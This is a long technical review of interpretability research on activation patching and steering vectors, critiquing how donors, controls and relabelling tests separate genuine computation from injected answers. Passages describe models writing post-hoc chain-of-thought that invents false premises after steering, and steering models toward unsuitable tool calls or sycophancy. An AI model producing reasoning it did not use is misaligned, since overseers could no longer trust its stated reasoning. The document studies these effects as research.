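On most tasks the probe did much better, with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama. This supports the other side, since successful states evidently share something besides the particular answer. But they may only share a tendency to produce a readable answer, because a patch also counted as failed when the model didn't write one.

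The case that the direction restores a computation is strongest on the arithmetic tasks, because the model shows its work and the answers are numbers rather than choices from a short list. In one question, Ali starts with $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama answered 121 under the direct prompt, but with the direction it wrote that $21 and $50 make $71. With the direction, it used 39 tokens per question on GSM8K and 3 on Boolean Expressions, where it evaluates formulas made of true and false. Its accuracy on those formulas reached 100 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the full chain, but three tokens leave no working to inspect.

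Multistep Arithmetic and GSM8K are also the only tasks where the task average raised scores by more than ten points over the direct prompt. In Llama, scores rose from 0 to 48 per cent on Multistep Arithmetic and from 9 to 32 per cent on GSM8K. An average over hundreds of questions cannot contain each question's answer, so this gain must come from something the questions share, perhaps a tendency to write out steps. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a compatible result on 32 word problems, where patching in activations from a different question's chain of thought moved the model's output toward what it produces with a chain of thought, though less than activations from the same question did.

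Written steps are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can produce them for an answer it did not derive. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered models away from correct answers on four yes/no tasks. Their steering direction was the difference between activations on questions the model went on to answer yes and on those it went on to answer no, measured just before the reasoning began. Steering often flipped the answer. Sometimes the model then invented a premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. At other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow.

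The comparison is limited because Cox and colleagues added their vector at every token, including the one where the model states its choice, while Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened once. It is also easier to invent a fact about a footballer than a series of correct sums that ends at a prescribed number. Grading the written steps on the arithmetic tasks would therefore be a good test. Mehrafarin and Konstas print sample outputs for eight questions but do not report how often the steps are valid.

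An activation that records an answer does not necessarily make the model produce it. "Answer" here means an example reply that shows the desired behaviour, not the gold label of a test question. The best evidence is Ye and colleagues' July 2026 comparison of sources for steering vectors. Vectors averaged over example replies alone were the weakest, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that requested the behaviour, read before the model replied, succeeded 48 per cent of the time. The prompt vectors still led by 20 to 29 points when Ye and colleagues chose layers and strengths on separate questions, so luck in choosing settings does not explain the difference. Removing the part of a vector that it shared with activations read just before a reply lowered its success, in one Gemma model from 52 to 31 per cent.

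The earlier patching results fit this. States from the last quarter of a chain, which are closest to the written answer, succeeded less often than states from the first quarter (22 against 34 per cent in Llama). Mehrafarin and Konstas avoid the problem by selecting states for their effect on the model's behaviour, regardless of what the states record. This makes their directions powerful, but it also makes them depend more directly on the gold label.

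Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, point out that a single change at the last layer and the last token of the prompt can affect only the first token of the reply. Mehrafarin and Konstas intervened with only two or three layers left, and in Qwen, pointing the state toward the successful mean worked better two layers later (85 per cent against 82). Much of the effect may therefore come from changing the first word or so of the reply. On a yes/no task, the procedure could supply the answer this way, since the first word can be the whole answer. On an arithmetic problem, the first word is more likely to be an opening such as "add", after which the model does the sum itself.

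One result does not fit the simplest version of this account. When Mehrafarin and Konstas pointed the state fully toward the successful mean at every generated token, accuracy fell to 6 per cent and the outputs ran to around a hundred tokens. A vector that only raised the answer's score might have made the model repeat the answer, which the scoring could often have accepted.

Wu and colleagues provide a way to separate these effects. They steered eight models toward calling a chosen software tool, such as a news service when the user had asked about the weather. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for two tools. It made the models name the target tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, although most targets were unsuitable by design. In three of the models, they compared this vector with one built only from the output rows of the tools' names. When they removed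 the part of the steering vector that pointed along the output rows at the last layer, at most 2 of 210 switches survived, so the vector had worked there by raising the name's score. At the middle layers where the steering vector had its largest advantage over the other vector, 92 to 100 per cent of the switches survived the removal, so it must have worked there in some other way.

Mehrafarin and Konstas report no such removal for their directions. Trying it would be informative because the output table seems to matter for steering in general. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that a steering vector's effect depends on how strongly the vector favours the target word when projected through that table.

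The most direct test would aim the direction at a wrong answer. The experimenter would pick a wrong option for each question, label the states by whether patching them produces that option, and build the direction as before. If the model then gave the chosen wrong answer about as often as it now gives the right one, the direction would be carrying whatever answer the experimenter selected. If the wrong answers were much harder to produce, the model would have to be contributing something that favours the correct answer. The experimenter should pick the wrong option at random where possible, because a direction aimed at the model's usual mistake could be restoring a faulty computation.

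Mehrafarin and Konstas's paper does not include this test, even in its appendices. The failed mean comes close to it on questions with two options, where every readable answer from a failed state is the one wrong option. Llama's accuracy with the failed mean was 5 per cent on StrategyQA and 7 per cent on Boolean Expressions, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model was therefore either giving the opposite answer almost every time, as expected if the direction carries answers, or often giving no readable answer. The paper does not report how many outputs were wrong and how many were unreadable, which would do much to settle whether the direction carries answers on these tasks.

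### The case for existence results

Mehrafarin and Konstas say they use the question-specific directions to establish what the model's activations can reach, and they leave finding a direction without labels to future work. For that purpose, the gold label can be used to search for a direction, since a successful search proves that a working direction exists. With the weights and prompt unchanged, one change to the activations before the first word was enough for Llama to solve 86 per cent of GSM8K. This rules out the explanation that the direct prompt fails on these problems because the model can't solve them in a few dozen tokens.

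An existence proof means less when the intervention itself could have supplied the answer. The addition experiment shows that a suitable direction is almost guaranteed to exist for a one-token answer, whether or not the model understands the question. A solution with several valid steps is much harder to encode in a single vector, so the arithmetic results are more impressive despite their lower scores.

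Oracle experiments also measure headroom, so failures can be as useful as successes. On a puzzle about tracking seven objects as people swap them, Qwen reached only 62 per cent with directions built from the correct answer, against 74 per cent with an ordinary chain of thought. This is a reason to look for a different intervention if the goal is to replace the chain on that task. The probe directions for addition flipped less than a tenth of the answers even with the strength adapted, so a better rule for setting the strength is unlikely to make them work.

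Headroom can also show where a label-free method has the best prospects. The task average recovered nothing overall, but on the two arithmetic tasks it recovered between 30 and 59 per cent of the gain from each question's own directions. It was not strictly label-free, because the average included the test questions, but each task had at least 250 questions, so any single one contributed very little.

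Finally, Mehrafarin and Konstas propose training a model to predict the directions, using about 8,800 question-direction pairs for each language model. Whether this can work depends largely on what the directions encode. If they encode how to begin, questions of the same type should have similar directions, and a predictor could learn them from examples. If they encode the answer, predicting the direction from the prompt is as hard as answering the question without any reasoning, which these language models do correctly only about half the time. The regressor's failure is consistent with the second possibility, but this was a single first attempt, and it could also have failed because the regressor was too simple or had too few examples.

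## Donor activations chosen by their outcome

Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged many states that had led to the right answer. Most patching studies instead copy a single state from one donor run, and the experimenter uses the gold label to choose that run. How much information about the answer the donor contains depends on how the experimenter chose it.

Experimenters often copy the donor activation from a run of the same problem under better conditions, such as an arithmetic question without a misleading passage. The copied state can contain whatever the model had computed by that point, so a copy taken just before the answer may reveal much more than one taken at the start. The donor can also be a successful run on a different input with the same class label. If the class is the answer, that run was about to produce the output the experimenter wants from the failed run. An experimenter can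 also add the missing fact to the prompt and copy a state from the new run. This donor supplies a premise, but a state copied at the last token of the prompt may already contain the conclusion.

### Successful runs with the same label

Xiao and colleagues selected donors by both class and outcome. In their test conversations, one of ten sounds plays behind the first turn, and the model must identify it in a four-option question at the end. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 70 per cent of these questions correctly when they came straight after the sound, and 56 per cent when the conversation had sixteen turns. For questions the model had failed, Xiao and colleagues replaced its layer 25 state (of 28 layers) at the last position of the question. The table gives the accuracy of the patched runs in sixteen-turn conversations.

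| Donor | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Different sound | 17 |
| Same sound, failed run | 22 |
| Same sound, successful run | 75 |

The failed donors are an informative control because they have the same sound but barely help. Xiao and colleagues conclude that failed states hold the sound in a format the last layers cannot use. The way they selected donors suggests a simpler explanation. A successful run is about to name the sound, and so few layers remain after the patch that the model may just complete the donor's answer. It would help to know how often a donor with a different sound makes the model name the donor's sound when that is one of the options, but the paper reports only whether the answer was right.

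Because the donor supplies the sound, a patch could succeed even if the failed run had lost the sound completely. The successful patches therefore cannot show that the failed runs still had it, though Xiao and colleagues take them as evidence of this. Their probe is better evidence, since it identified the sound in 48 per cent of failed sixteen-turn trials, against 10 per cent by chance. They also tried an intervention that did not supply the sound, increasing the model's attention to the turn in which it played. This raised accuracy by at most 3.7 points, compared with 1.3 points for the same boost to a randomly chosen turn.

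### A prompt that states the missing fact

Li and colleagues' donor was the original question plus one sentence stating the hidden constraint, such as that the car has to be at the car wash. They therefore did not need a record of which runs had succeeded. Qwen3-14B's accuracy was 94 per cent with that sentence in the prompt and 76 per cent without it.

Li and colleagues copied the state at the last token of this longer prompt, at layer 27 of 40, into the run on the original question. Across 100 scenarios, the average log-odds of the correct answer over the tempting one rose from 1.40 to 7.78 nats (units of natural logarithm), which multiplies the odds by about 590. They do not report the accuracy of the patched runs. The average already favoured the correct answer before the patch, so the increase does not show how many wrong answers the patch corrected.

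Their specificity test checks whether the donor simply carried the answer. Each question has a twin in which the constraint does not apply, so the tempting answer is right. A donor that carried only "drive" should push the twin toward "drive" as well. Li and colleagues set a limit of 1 nat in advance, and the twins moved 0.84 nats in the wrong direction. That is close to the limit but small compared with the 6.38 nats on the original questions. The later layers of Qwen3-14B therefore seem to have combined the donor with the rest of the question. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had almost no effect on either version (−0.07 and +0.03 nats).

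Li and colleagues mention a control that shuffles donors among questions but give no result for it, so we don't know whether a donor with an unrelated constraint would have worked. Testing such a donor would show whether the particular constraint matters or whether a general signal that the question has a catch is enough. They also don't report results for random vectors.

### Noise in place of the clean run

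Random vectors matter a great deal in Tai's (2026) study of arithmetic, *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*. Tai used problems that a model solves with a clean prompt but answers with a wrong number when the prompt contains a misleading addition, and ran each problem both ways. While the model generated its first token for the altered prompt, Tai replaced its state at one layer with a donor state. The model then wrote out its solution without further interference, and the problem counted as recovered if the final number matched the gold label.

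Tai scored only problems that the model answered correctly with the clean prompt and incorrectly with the altered one. Of the 404 problems scanned for Llama3-8B with one kind of misleading prompt, which Tai calls "puzzle", 303 had a correct clean answer and 100 met both conditions. Because every scored problem has a wrong altered answer, recovery without a patch is zero by construction, and the score cannot measure how often a patch would make a right answer wrong.

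Suppose a clean donor recovers 45 per cent of such problems. The donor may have restored something the model had worked out about the problem. Alternatively, any large disturbance may wipe out the effect of the misleading text, letting the model solve the problem from the question still in its prompt. A random vector would then do just as well. Both explanations are compatible with the same clean-donor results at every layer, so those results cannot distinguish them. Tai states as a theorem that a rule using only clean-donor results must classify both cases the same way, and so misclassifies one of them. Randomizing the rule still leaves a worst-case error rate of at least one half.

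Tai therefore measured the contrast

$$D_s = p_{\text{clean}} - p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of problems recovered with a donor from source $s$. One source was random numbers with the same spread as the clean state, which tests whether the content of the state matters. Another was a vector of zeros, which tests whether removing the old state is enough. Tai also used clean states from a different layer.

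Choosing the layer and making these comparisons on the same problems would bring back the winner's curse. Tai first tried clean donors at every other layer on 30 problems, and repeatedly split these in half to check that layers chosen on one half also did better on the other. Tai then fixed the layer and the length of the patch, and compared the sources on separate problems. For Qwen2.5-7B and the puzzle prompts, the best layer recovered 60 per cent of the problems used to choose it, but only 47 per cent of 100 problems in a rerun and 40 per cent in the audit. The two halves agreed on the single best layer in only a third of the splits, so Tai treats a band of layers as the finding.

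The table shows the share of problems recovered in the audits, in per cent. "Few-shot" is Tai's name for another kind of misleading prompt.

| Model and prompt | Problems | Clean | Random | Zero | Other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, puzzle | 100 | 45 | 42 | 31 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, puzzle | 100 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B, few-shot | 100 | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, few-shot | 22 | 45 | 42 | 41 | 14 |

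The true donor clearly beat noise in only one of the four cases, Llama3-8B with few-shot prompts, where it led by 18 points (95 per cent interval 8 to 28), though the random vectors came from a single seed. Even there, noise recovered about three quarters as many problems as the clean state. For the puzzle prompts, the difference was under three points in either direction. The last row has too few problems to support a conclusion, with an interval from −18 to +27 points.

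Tai labels both puzzle cases "identity-light", which is a weaker claim than saying the donor's content made no difference. The label means the interval for the advantage over noise lies below a margin of 25 points, which Tai set before the audit, so a case with a real advantage of ten points could get the same label. The procedure also allows up to a 20 per cent chance of a wrong label, which is a loose standard for a claim about mechanism.

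Noise did better than zeros on the puzzle prompts, so the size of the replacement vector seems to matter. With few-shot prompts, a real state from the wrong layer did much worse than noise. Such a mismatch alone could explain another of Xiao and colleagues' results, that patching eight layers earlier raised accuracy by at most 7 points. They concluded that the usable information is in later layers, but they had inserted the donor's state from the original layer each time.

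Tai also tried donors from other problems, using Qwen2.5-7B and the puzzle prompts. In a set of 30 problems, these donors recovered 43 per cent, while each problem's own clean state recovered 60 per cent. In a set of 31, a single fixed donor used for every problem recovered 55 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for the problems' own clean states and 39 per cent for noise. One fixed vector cannot contain the answers to 31 different problems, so most of this recovery did not depend on the donor containing the answer.

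In the audio study, by contrast, disturbance alone barely helped. After the patch, Tai's models still had hundreds of tokens to solve the problem, while Xiao and colleagues' model only had to name an option. A control that succeeds in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the other, and each study needs its own control.

### Same rule, different tokens

Random vectors remove all of the donor's content. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used a control that keeps the rule and changes the tokens. The task is to complete a pattern of three arbitrary tokens that follows either ABA or ABB. Gemma 2-2B completes 17 per cent of ABA patterns correctly after one worked example and 99 per cent after ten.

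Wessel took donor activations from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with one, at selected attention heads (the units of an attention block that each move information between positions separately). In the matched condition, the donor and recipient prompts ended with the same unfinished pattern, so the donor could have carried the missing token itself. Wessel therefore added donors that followed the same rule with entirely different tokens, which could carry the rule but not the answer. Wessel ran this control on the "symbolic induction" heads, which appear to work out the rule. The table gives percentage accuracy on ABA patterns, and its last column shows the results of patching randomly chosen heads outside the mechanism.

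| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Different tokens | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, donors without the answer token worked as well as matched ones, which is strong evidence that these heads carry the rule. Donors without the answer token produced only 69 per cent of the matched gain in Gemma and 52 per cent in Qwen, so part of the effect probably depends on particular tokens. Patching all the relevant heads together raised Gemma's accuracy to 88 per cent, but those donors were all matched. Wessel argues that injecting the answer would have produced the full 99 per cent, but an imperfect injection could also have produced 88, so the results from donors without the answer token are better evidence.

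Wessel also patched prompts that contained no examples. An unfinished pattern A B then has no correct completion, because nothing in the prompt indicates the rule. Gemma completed it with A 56 per cent of the time when given an ABA donor, and with B 73 per cent of the time when given an ABB donor. The donor's rule determined which answer counted as correct, so these scores measure how well the rule transfers, not a usable improvement.

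### What the patch acts on

A well-chosen donor can change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for patches that replace only one direction of an activation. If $h_A$ is the donor's activation, $h_B$ the recipient's and $v$ a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

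$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Now suppose that $v = (u + w)/\sqrt{2}$, where $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular and also have length 1. The value along $u$ differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. The value along $w$ could affect the output but is the same for both prompts. The patch then adds

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(u \cdot h_A - u \cdot h_B)\,(u + w).$$

The patch thus turns a difference that normally has no effect on the model's output into a change along $w$, which alters the answer. Neither prompt would have produced that change without the patch.

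Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2 Small, on sentences in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. They used the desired outputs to search for a direction in one feed-forward block that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, although removing that part should have made little difference. Patching the whole activation slightly increased the preference for the right name. The same search in the residual stream found a direction that passed these checks, and they recommend searching there. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) is a published response to the 2023 preprint of this work.

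Xiao, Li and Tai's experiments all replaced a whole state in the residual stream, so they avoid this particular problem. A more general one remains, because the effect of a patch depends on the state of everything left unpatched. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare two ways of measuring how much a component matters. Let $Y(c,r)$ be the score for the right answer when the component's activation comes from run $c$ and the rest of the model is processing run $r$. With $g$ for a good run and $b$ for a bad one, the two measurements are

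$$\text{restoring} = Y(g,b) - Y(b,b), \qquad \text{damaging} = Y(g,g) - Y(b,g).$$

The difference between the effect of restoring a component in a bad run and the effect of damaging it in a good run is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored one attention head in a bad run of GPT-2 Small, the score rose by 2.58, but damaging the same head in a good run lowered it by only 0.29. A ranking of components can therefore depend heavily on the direction of the patch. The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996 when the good and bad prompts differed by a single word. On the task with names, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium.

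Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be large only if the two runs differ both in the patched component and elsewhere, and the later layers respond nonlinearly. A donor from a nearly identical prompt is therefore safer than one from another conversation. The experiments on sounds, constraints and arithmetic all show that a donor can change the answer when it restores a state in a worse run, but the same component may matter much less in a run that is already going well.

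### Retrieving a donor without the label

To use a donor method on a new input $x$, someone would need a library of stored states and a retrieval rule that chooses one of them without reading the label of $x$,

$$\text{donor} = \rho(x;\theta).$$

The library is part of $\theta$, so it can include past inputs with their gold labels and a record of which runs succeeded.

Tai's fixed donor comes closest to a deployable method, because it uses the same state every time and so needs no retrieval. However, Tai tested it only on problems chosen with gold labels, and a user would still have to recognise which prompts are misleading. A simpler alternative is to have the same model paraphrase the altered prompt, which needs no access to activations. This recovered 50 per cent of the problems in a set of 30, compared with 60 per cent for clean donors.

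For the audio questions, the obvious rule is to identify the sound with the probe and retrieve a successful run that has that sound. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well this would work on the failed sixteen-turn questions. The probe is right on 48 per cent of them. If a donor with the right sound succeeds 75 per cent of the time and one with the wrong sound 17 per cent, and the probe's errors are unrelated to whether the patch works, the expected accuracy is

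$$0.48 \times 0.75 + 0.52 \times 0.17 \approx 0.45.$$

Using the probe's prediction as the answer would be right 48 per cent of the time, slightly more often than retrieving a donor, and would take less work. Across all sixteen-turn questions, the probe is right 70 per cent of the time and the model 56 per cent. The probe can recognise only the ten sounds in its training data, but a donor library indexed by those sounds would have the same limit.

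Retrieval is more promising when the donor supplies a premise that the model can combine with the question. Li and colleagues propose training a gate to decide for each question whether to patch, though they have not built one. Results on their twin questions suggest that a mistaken patch would usually do little harm in Qwen3-14B, so some false alarms would be acceptable. Finding a donor with the right constraint would be harder, since Li and colleagues made theirs by writing the constraint into each question by hand.

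## Tests of what a successful intervention has changed

An intervention can lead to a correct answer in several ways. It may change an intermediate value that the model then uses, strengthen a concept that the model applies to the question, or raise the score of one particular answer. These effects give the same result on the original question, but an experimenter can distinguish them by changing something else, such as the next step of the problem or the letters attached to the options.

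### Editing a state that later steps use

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, used a task with exact rules. The model reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. A state has a visible part, which takes one of four values, and a hidden bit. The visible part is a tally of the moves, so their order makes no difference to it. The hidden bit does depend on order, and swapping two moves can reverse it while leaving the visible part the same. If $v$ is the visible part, $h$ the hidden bit and $m$ the next move, the new bit is

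$$h' = h \oplus f(m, v),$$

which means that the move and the visible part together determine whether the bit flips. Shih and colleagues used two such systems, $Q_8$ and $D_8$, which take their names from the algebraic groups that define them.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out the running states. At the token where the model had just written the current bit, they then changed the activation at layer 12 and left the written text alone:

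$$\tilde z = z + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average activation in state $s$, and $\tilde s$ is the same state with its hidden bit reversed. $\Pi_U$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace called the register. If the model computes from the register, its next bit should be the one the move produces from the edited state. This happened on 80 per cent of test items in $Q_8$ and 91 per cent in $D_8$, compared with about 2 per cent for edits in random subspaces of the same dimension.

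Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and swapped the next move for one with a different outcome, because an edit that only pushed the output toward one bit value would be right for some moves and wrong for others. The model's output matched the outcome of the move in the prompt more often than that of the alternative move, by 0.57 in $Q_8$ and 0.68 in $D_8$. Since there are only two possible bits, this means the output matched the move in the prompt on about 79 and 84 per cent of items.

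Shih and colleagues also addressed the main weakness of Xiao and colleagues' audio experiment, where a successful donor was about to give the answer scored as correct. They copied an activation from a run that was in the desired state but whose own next move led to the opposite bit. The model followed the move in its own prompt on 80 per cent of items in $Q_8$ and 90 per cent in $D_8$. If the donor had supplied its answer, the model would have given the opposite bit, so these edits supplied a state rather than an answer.

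The results were even stronger in a second model, Mistral-7B, but only after the same special training. The original models, and versions trained on the same problems with only the final answers, stayed at chance. This is good evidence that a model can have an editable state of this kind, but weak evidence that ordinary models do.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for a similar state in a model without that training. The state was the carry in addition, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to ten or more. At the end of the prompt, probes on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct identified the carry into a column about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Dalton then chose pairs of sums in which reversing one carry should change exactly one digit of the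 answer. Any other change counted as a failure.

Few interventions met that standard. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the predicted answer for 12.5 per cent of 64 pairs, and for 1.6 per cent in an earlier training checkpoint of the same model. Patching whole activations at eight tokens never produced the predicted answer. Dalton points out that the edits may have been in the wrong place, or that the model may not represent carries in this form at all. A looser measure, such as how often the answer changed, could have made the same interventions look successful.

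### Function vectors and natural-sized changes

Most steering targets have no known update rule, so Shih and colleagues devised a weaker test for them. They applied it to function vectors, which are steering vectors made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. For translation into Spanish, the prompt gave ten worked examples, such as "dog" with "perro", and then a new word. A shuffled version of the prompt paired the same Spanish words with the wrong English ones. Adding the function vector at the last token of the shuffled prompt made the correct translation more likely.

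One explanation is that the vector recreates the activation the model would have had with correct examples. If so, copying that activation from the correct prompt should also work, and so should the vector when scaled to the size of the natural activation difference between the two prompts. Shih and colleagues tried both on 64 new prompts for each of two models and measured the gain in the log-odds of the right answer over a fixed alternative. The table gives each gain as a percentage of the gain from a reference patch, which copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

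| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, all later layers | 100 | 100 |
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer | 1.4 | −1.5 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Function vector, effective length | 54 | 82 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 67 | −3 |
| Random direction, same length | 18 | −32 |

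Both predictions failed. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, the vector for a different task worked slightly better than the matching vector, so the effect was not specific to the task. In Llama, the effect was task-specific but still did not come from recreating the natural activation at that layer.

The reference patch made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 prompts. This is not a strong result, because the patch includes the last layer and so gives the model the same scores for the first token of the answer as the correct prompt would. Shih and colleagues warn that this reference is not an upper bound. A long steering vector can in principle raise the odds of the right answer more than good examples do, and so score above 100.

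The failure of the one-layer patch supports only a narrow conclusion. The earlier tokens still contained the shuffled examples, and later layers could read them again, so the natural state may be spread over several tokens or layers. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and one layer per model, and they chose the layer because steering worked well there.

In another experiment, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had converted the vector into a representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases tested, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, where other vectors of the same length also affected the answer.

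Large pushes can put activations outside the range that a model normally produces, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many other kinds of intervention do the same. This is harmless when the difference does not affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the model does not normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. The two cases are hard to tell apart because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, nobody knows in advance which interventions in a real network succeed for the right reason.

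### Comparison directions with equal side effects

In the function-vector experiment, the comparison directions had the same length as the vector under test. Equal length does not mean equal disturbance, because a model may respond strongly to a push in one direction and hardly at all to another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, matched directions by their side effects instead. They ran the model on neutral prompts, unrelated to the behaviour, and measured

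$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of every direction until $\kappa$ was between 0.09 and 0.11. They could then compare how much each direction changes the behaviour for the same amount of disturbance elsewhere.

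The main test used Qwen3-14B and a vector meant to make the model contradict users who are wrong. The vector came from contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard method of taking the difference between average activations on paired examples of opposite behaviour. The test compared this vector with 320 directions from each of three families. Directions in the first family were completely random. Those in the second were random within the eight dimensions in which the model's activations vary most. The third family came from rebuilding the vector after swapping the two examples in a random selection of the same pairs, which should remove the behaviour and keep everything else about the construction.

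The real vector raised the behaviour score by 4.23. The table shows how much the comparison directions changed it, and how many of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

| Family | 95th percentile of effect | Directions that beat the real vector | Cosine above 0.5 | Gate on the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% | passed |
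| Main activation dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% | passed |
| Randomly reversed pairs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% | failed |

The vector failed the last gate because four of the 320 directions did better, which gives a p-value of 1.6 per cent, and Luo and colleagues had set the threshold at 1 per cent in advance. They had also set a gate for the questions where steering works worst, based on the seventh-lowest effect among 128 test questions. The real vector's effect on that question was 1.5 in the wrong direction, and it failed this gate against all three families. The complete test required every gate to pass, so the overall result was negative. Luo and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the vector is unspecific, because they never measured how often the gate for the worst questions would detect a good vector.

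They call the problem with the third family alignment leakage. Let $d_i$ be the difference in activations for pair $i$, and let $\epsilon_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The comparison direction is then

$$v_{\text{rand}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i d_i.$$

If every pair gave the same difference $d$, this sum would be $d$ multiplied by some number. Adjusting its strength would then bring back the original vector or its exact opposite, and the randomization would have removed nothing except the sign. Real pairs agree only partly. With $u$ as the direction of the real vector, the spread of the cosines is approximately

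$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i \cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i \rVert)},$$

where rms is the root mean square over pairs. For this vector $A$ was 0.61, and the measured spread was 0.58. Collecting more pairs does not help, because the part of the sum that lies along $u$ and the rest of it shrink at the same rate.

All four directions that beat the real vector had cosines above 0.8 with it, so they were nearly copies of it. The p-value is still valid if each pair was equally likely to point either way, but the comparison cannot distinguish the real vector from its near neighbours. A comparison with random directions has the opposite weakness, because those directions were almost perpendicular to the real vector. They still produced 26 per cent of its effect on average, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 produced 73 per cent. Beating random directions is therefore only weak evidence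 that this particular direction is special.

Vectors for switching from English to French passed the complete test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Vectors for reducing toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. All three passes became failures when a sensitivity analysis slightly relaxed the assumption about the pairs.

Random directions can also have effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one moved the measured outcome by 7.8 percentage points. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) describes a stricter control, the vector for a rival concept. Vectors built from requests to follow different ethical frameworks share any general effect of such requests, which a random vector lacks. If the rival vector works equally well, the effect does not depend on which framework was requested.

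### Steering that beat its controls

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, got a more favourable result with similar controls. Raj steered four models toward and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, again with CAA vectors. Raj chose the layers and strengths on validation data, fixed them, and then tested the resulting 109 settings on new questions. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, nearly the same as the 12.5-point gain on the validation data.

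For each setting, Raj drew 20 directions from each of three families: random directions of the same length, directions from randomly reversed pairs, and random directions matched by KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours. The average gain from each family was below half a point, so the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the 12.4-point gain.

However, the averages make the controls look weaker than they are. Reversing pairs at random is as likely to produce a direction that points backward as one that points forward, so these controls average about zero even if many of them are near copies of the real vector. A general disturbance that always moved answers the same way would also tend to cancel out, because Raj's average combines settings that increase a behaviour with settings that reduce it.

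A comparison within each setting avoids both problems. The real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the same-length directions in 96 per cent of settings and that of the KL-matched directions in 84 per cent. It beat the 97.5th percentile of the directions from randomly reversed pairs in 72.5 per cent of settings, and in only 53 per cent for Llama 3.1. Alignment leakage would produce this pattern, though Raj does not report the cosines. Raj treats these percentages as descriptive because each family has 20 directions.

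The two studies are therefore compatible. Luo and colleagues asked whether one vector could pass every gate at a strict threshold, while Raj asked whether learned vectors generally do better than arbitrary ones. Raj's results across several models and behaviours are good evidence that they do. Raj acknowledges that the results don't establish that each vector is the only direction that would work.

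### Relabelling the answer options

A vector can beat every comparison direction by raising the score of the letter C. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by keeping the vector fixed and changing what the letters stand for. In its main dataset, NormBank, the task is to judge whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. The CAA vectors were built from prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Suppose such a vector is meant to move answers from taboo to expected, but the test prompt uses A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. The vector should favour A if it carries the meaning and C if it carries the letter.

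The table gives averages over four models and three pairs of labels. Each number is the change in the log-likelihood of the target relative to the label the vector should move away from, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

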